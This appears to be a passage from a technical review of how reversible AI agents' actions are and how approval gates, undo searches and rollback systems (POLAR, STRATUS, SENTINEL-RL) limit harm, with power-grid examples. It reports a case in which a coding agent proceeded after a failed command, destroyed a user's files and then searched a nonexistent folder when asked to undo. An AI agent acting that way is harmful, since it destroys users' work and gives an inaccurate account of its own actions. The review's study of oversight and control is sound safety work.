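| Delayed deletion | Yes, until the delay ends | Use of the item while it is hidden |
| Automatic reversion | Yes, for the settings | Service until the deadline |
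| Compensating steps | Sometimes; otherwise they reach an acceptable state | Fees, time and other people's reactions |
| Staged rollout, load blocks, test movements | No, they limit the loss | The harm to the first part |
| Ramp limit | No, it limits the loss | The effect of the change before someone stops it |
| Spare equipment | It restores the service, not the damaged machine | Service during installation, and the spare itself |

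### Rating actions by how well people can undo them

Automation can treat reversible actions differently only if someone decides which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes for AI agents' tools.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
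| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without authorisation |

An action can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Opening a feeder's breaker fails the last condition almost at once, because customers' equipment reacts. The scheme puts all changes to physical state in R3 or above, so it would distinguish reading a meter from opening a breaker, but not a harmless breaker operation from a risky one.

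Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software. Developers can already label MCP tools as read-only, as destructive or as affecting the outside world. The researchers converted these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and found 118 disagreements. The labels implied a more severe class for 85 tools and a less severe one for 33. In 20 cases, an agent following the labels could have acted alone where the researchers' classification required approval. Some disagreement was inevitable because developers can't use the existing labels to mark actions that can be compensated for.

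The 118 cases don't show which rating was right. The new ratings are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance, and nobody has validated them independently. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. The review produced ratings for 148 tools, and 75 of those matched the drafts. Of the 31 tools that the drafts called restorable, only one kept that rating, and the other 30 were rated harder to undo. This is the study's most worrying result for a policy that lets agents take restorable actions alone.

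The recovery tests are stronger evidence because the researchers carried out the actions and checked what was restored. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited the same file, and software tried to remove the agent's change.

| Recovery method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old copy | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
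| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the changes | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the file. Restoring the old copy returned the file exactly to its earlier state, so a test that compares only the before and after states would pass. The same thing happened in a database, where removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added.

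In Git, software that records successive versions of files, the undo command removed the wrong change. The command steps back by one version, and a colleague had saved a newer version after the agent's, so it removed the colleague's version from the record and left the agent's in place. A grid operator who restores last night's switch positions could similarly reverse a colleague's repair.

### Searching for a way back

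Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use software to look for an undo sequence before each action. A person first writes rules for every tool that changes something, stating which other tool can undo it, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these rules for a complete sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score from 0 to 1:

- An exact undo scores the rule-writer's confidence in the rule, *w*.
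- A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss).
- An irreversible step, or one with outside effects, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. A compensating step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, but a loss of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.72, so POLAR blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecommunications company. The table shows how POLAR changed the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1.

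| Setting | Four models that were weakest on airline tasks | Two strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 to +0.18 | −0.12 and −0.07 |
| Shop | −0.10 to +0.03 | −0.24 and −0.21 |
| Telecommunications | −0.05 to +0.05 | −0.06 and +0.02 |

Scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The shop results suggest that the method can backfire by blocking actions customers may legitimately want. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which the agent can't undo.

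The gains may not come from the search either. In a separate test on airline tasks, one version had almost no usable undo rules, so it blocked nearly every change. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, a difference well within the margin of error. A weak agent may score better when it changes less. The score also doesn't measure prevented harm, and POLAR never carried out the undo sequences to see whether they worked.

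### Undoing failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply undo to agents that repair cloud computing systems. Their system measures how badly the cloud is doing with a severity score, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. An agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything.
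3. If the severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the repair.
4. If the severity is higher or the system has crashed, another agent undoes the commands in reverse order, and the first can try a different repair.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system returns to the state where severity was 15.

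STRATUS allows only actions that have a matching undo step. It rejects destructive commands or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two sets of test problems, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents, and Chen and colleagues credit much of this to its ability to undo and retry. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

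Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, but the proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They acknowledge that this is hard to achieve for every change, especially those that involve outside systems. The proof also doesn't cover severity during a repair. In the faulty upgrade, severity doubled from 15 to 30 before the undo, and on a power grid the time before an undo could be long enough to trip a line. The severity score includes only problems that the monitoring detects, so the system could keep a repair that caused damage the monitoring missed.

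### Letting automation take only reversible actions

These methods suggest a simple policy in which automation takes reversible actions alone and a person approves the rest. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, propose it for software that responds to intruders in a company's network. The system may look up information freely. It may quarantine an inbox or take another reversible step once a second program has reviewed the reasoning. It must wait for a person before disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network. Every proposed action must come with a script for reversing it. (Another part of the paper requires human approval for every change to the infrastructure, so it's unclear how much the system may do alone.)

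The policy is attractive because it focuses people's attention on the commands that could cause the largest unrecoverable losses, but it may not save them much attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless office and customer-service tasks under a similar rule, which would have required approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an approval request. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed just one request, because very few actions were edits to private files.

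The policy also fails when the right emergency response is itself irreversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class disconnecting a computer as irreversible, so the request must wait for an analyst, and an intruder can keep moving through the network in the meantime. Their system recommends an action in a median of 6.3 seconds, but the breakdown of that time leaves out the analyst's decision. On a power grid, the policy would forbid automatic load shedding, because some customers' losses are permanent. Designers therefore need a short list of irreversible protective actions that people have approved in advance, each with fixed triggers and a maximum size.

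An untested undo can be worse than none, because automation is then allowed to take actions that are only assumed to be reversible. If *q* is the probability that the undo works, *C* is the cost of a successful undo and *L* is the loss when it fails, a wrong action costs *qC* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average. If *C* is $1,000 and *L* is $2 million, each percentage point drop in *q* adds about $20,000 to that average.

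| Undo works | Average cost of a wrong action |
|---|---|
| Always | $1,000 |
| 99.9 per cent of the time | $2,999 |
| 99 per cent of the time | $20,990 |
| 90 per cent of the time | $200,900 |

Even if an undo works 99 per cent of the time, nearly all of the loss comes from the rare failures. By the rule for testing gates in an earlier section, 300 successful trials in a row would show only that the undo fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of their reversal scripts. AWS had built a quick way to reverse its address updates, but in the October 2025 outage that feature blocked the repair.

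An agent's own record of its actions is a poor basis for undoing them. Vanlightly describes a user who asked the coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the files one by one, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on systems and people outside the agent.

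Actions that are reversible individually can also add up to a permanent loss when they need the same resources for recovery. Suppose eight batteries each discharge 10 MWh in the afternoon, four hours before the evening peak. Each can recharge at 5 MW, which would take two hours, so a gate that checked each command separately would classify it as reversible. But the network has only 10 MW to spare for charging. Ignoring losses, it needs eight hours to replace all 80 MWh, so half of the energy will be missing at the peak. A gate could prevent this by tracking how much of the shared charging capacity the discharges will need. Ten megawatts for four hours is 40 MWh, enough to recharge four batteries, so the fifth request would need a person's approval. Repair crews and spare transformers need to be tracked in the same way.
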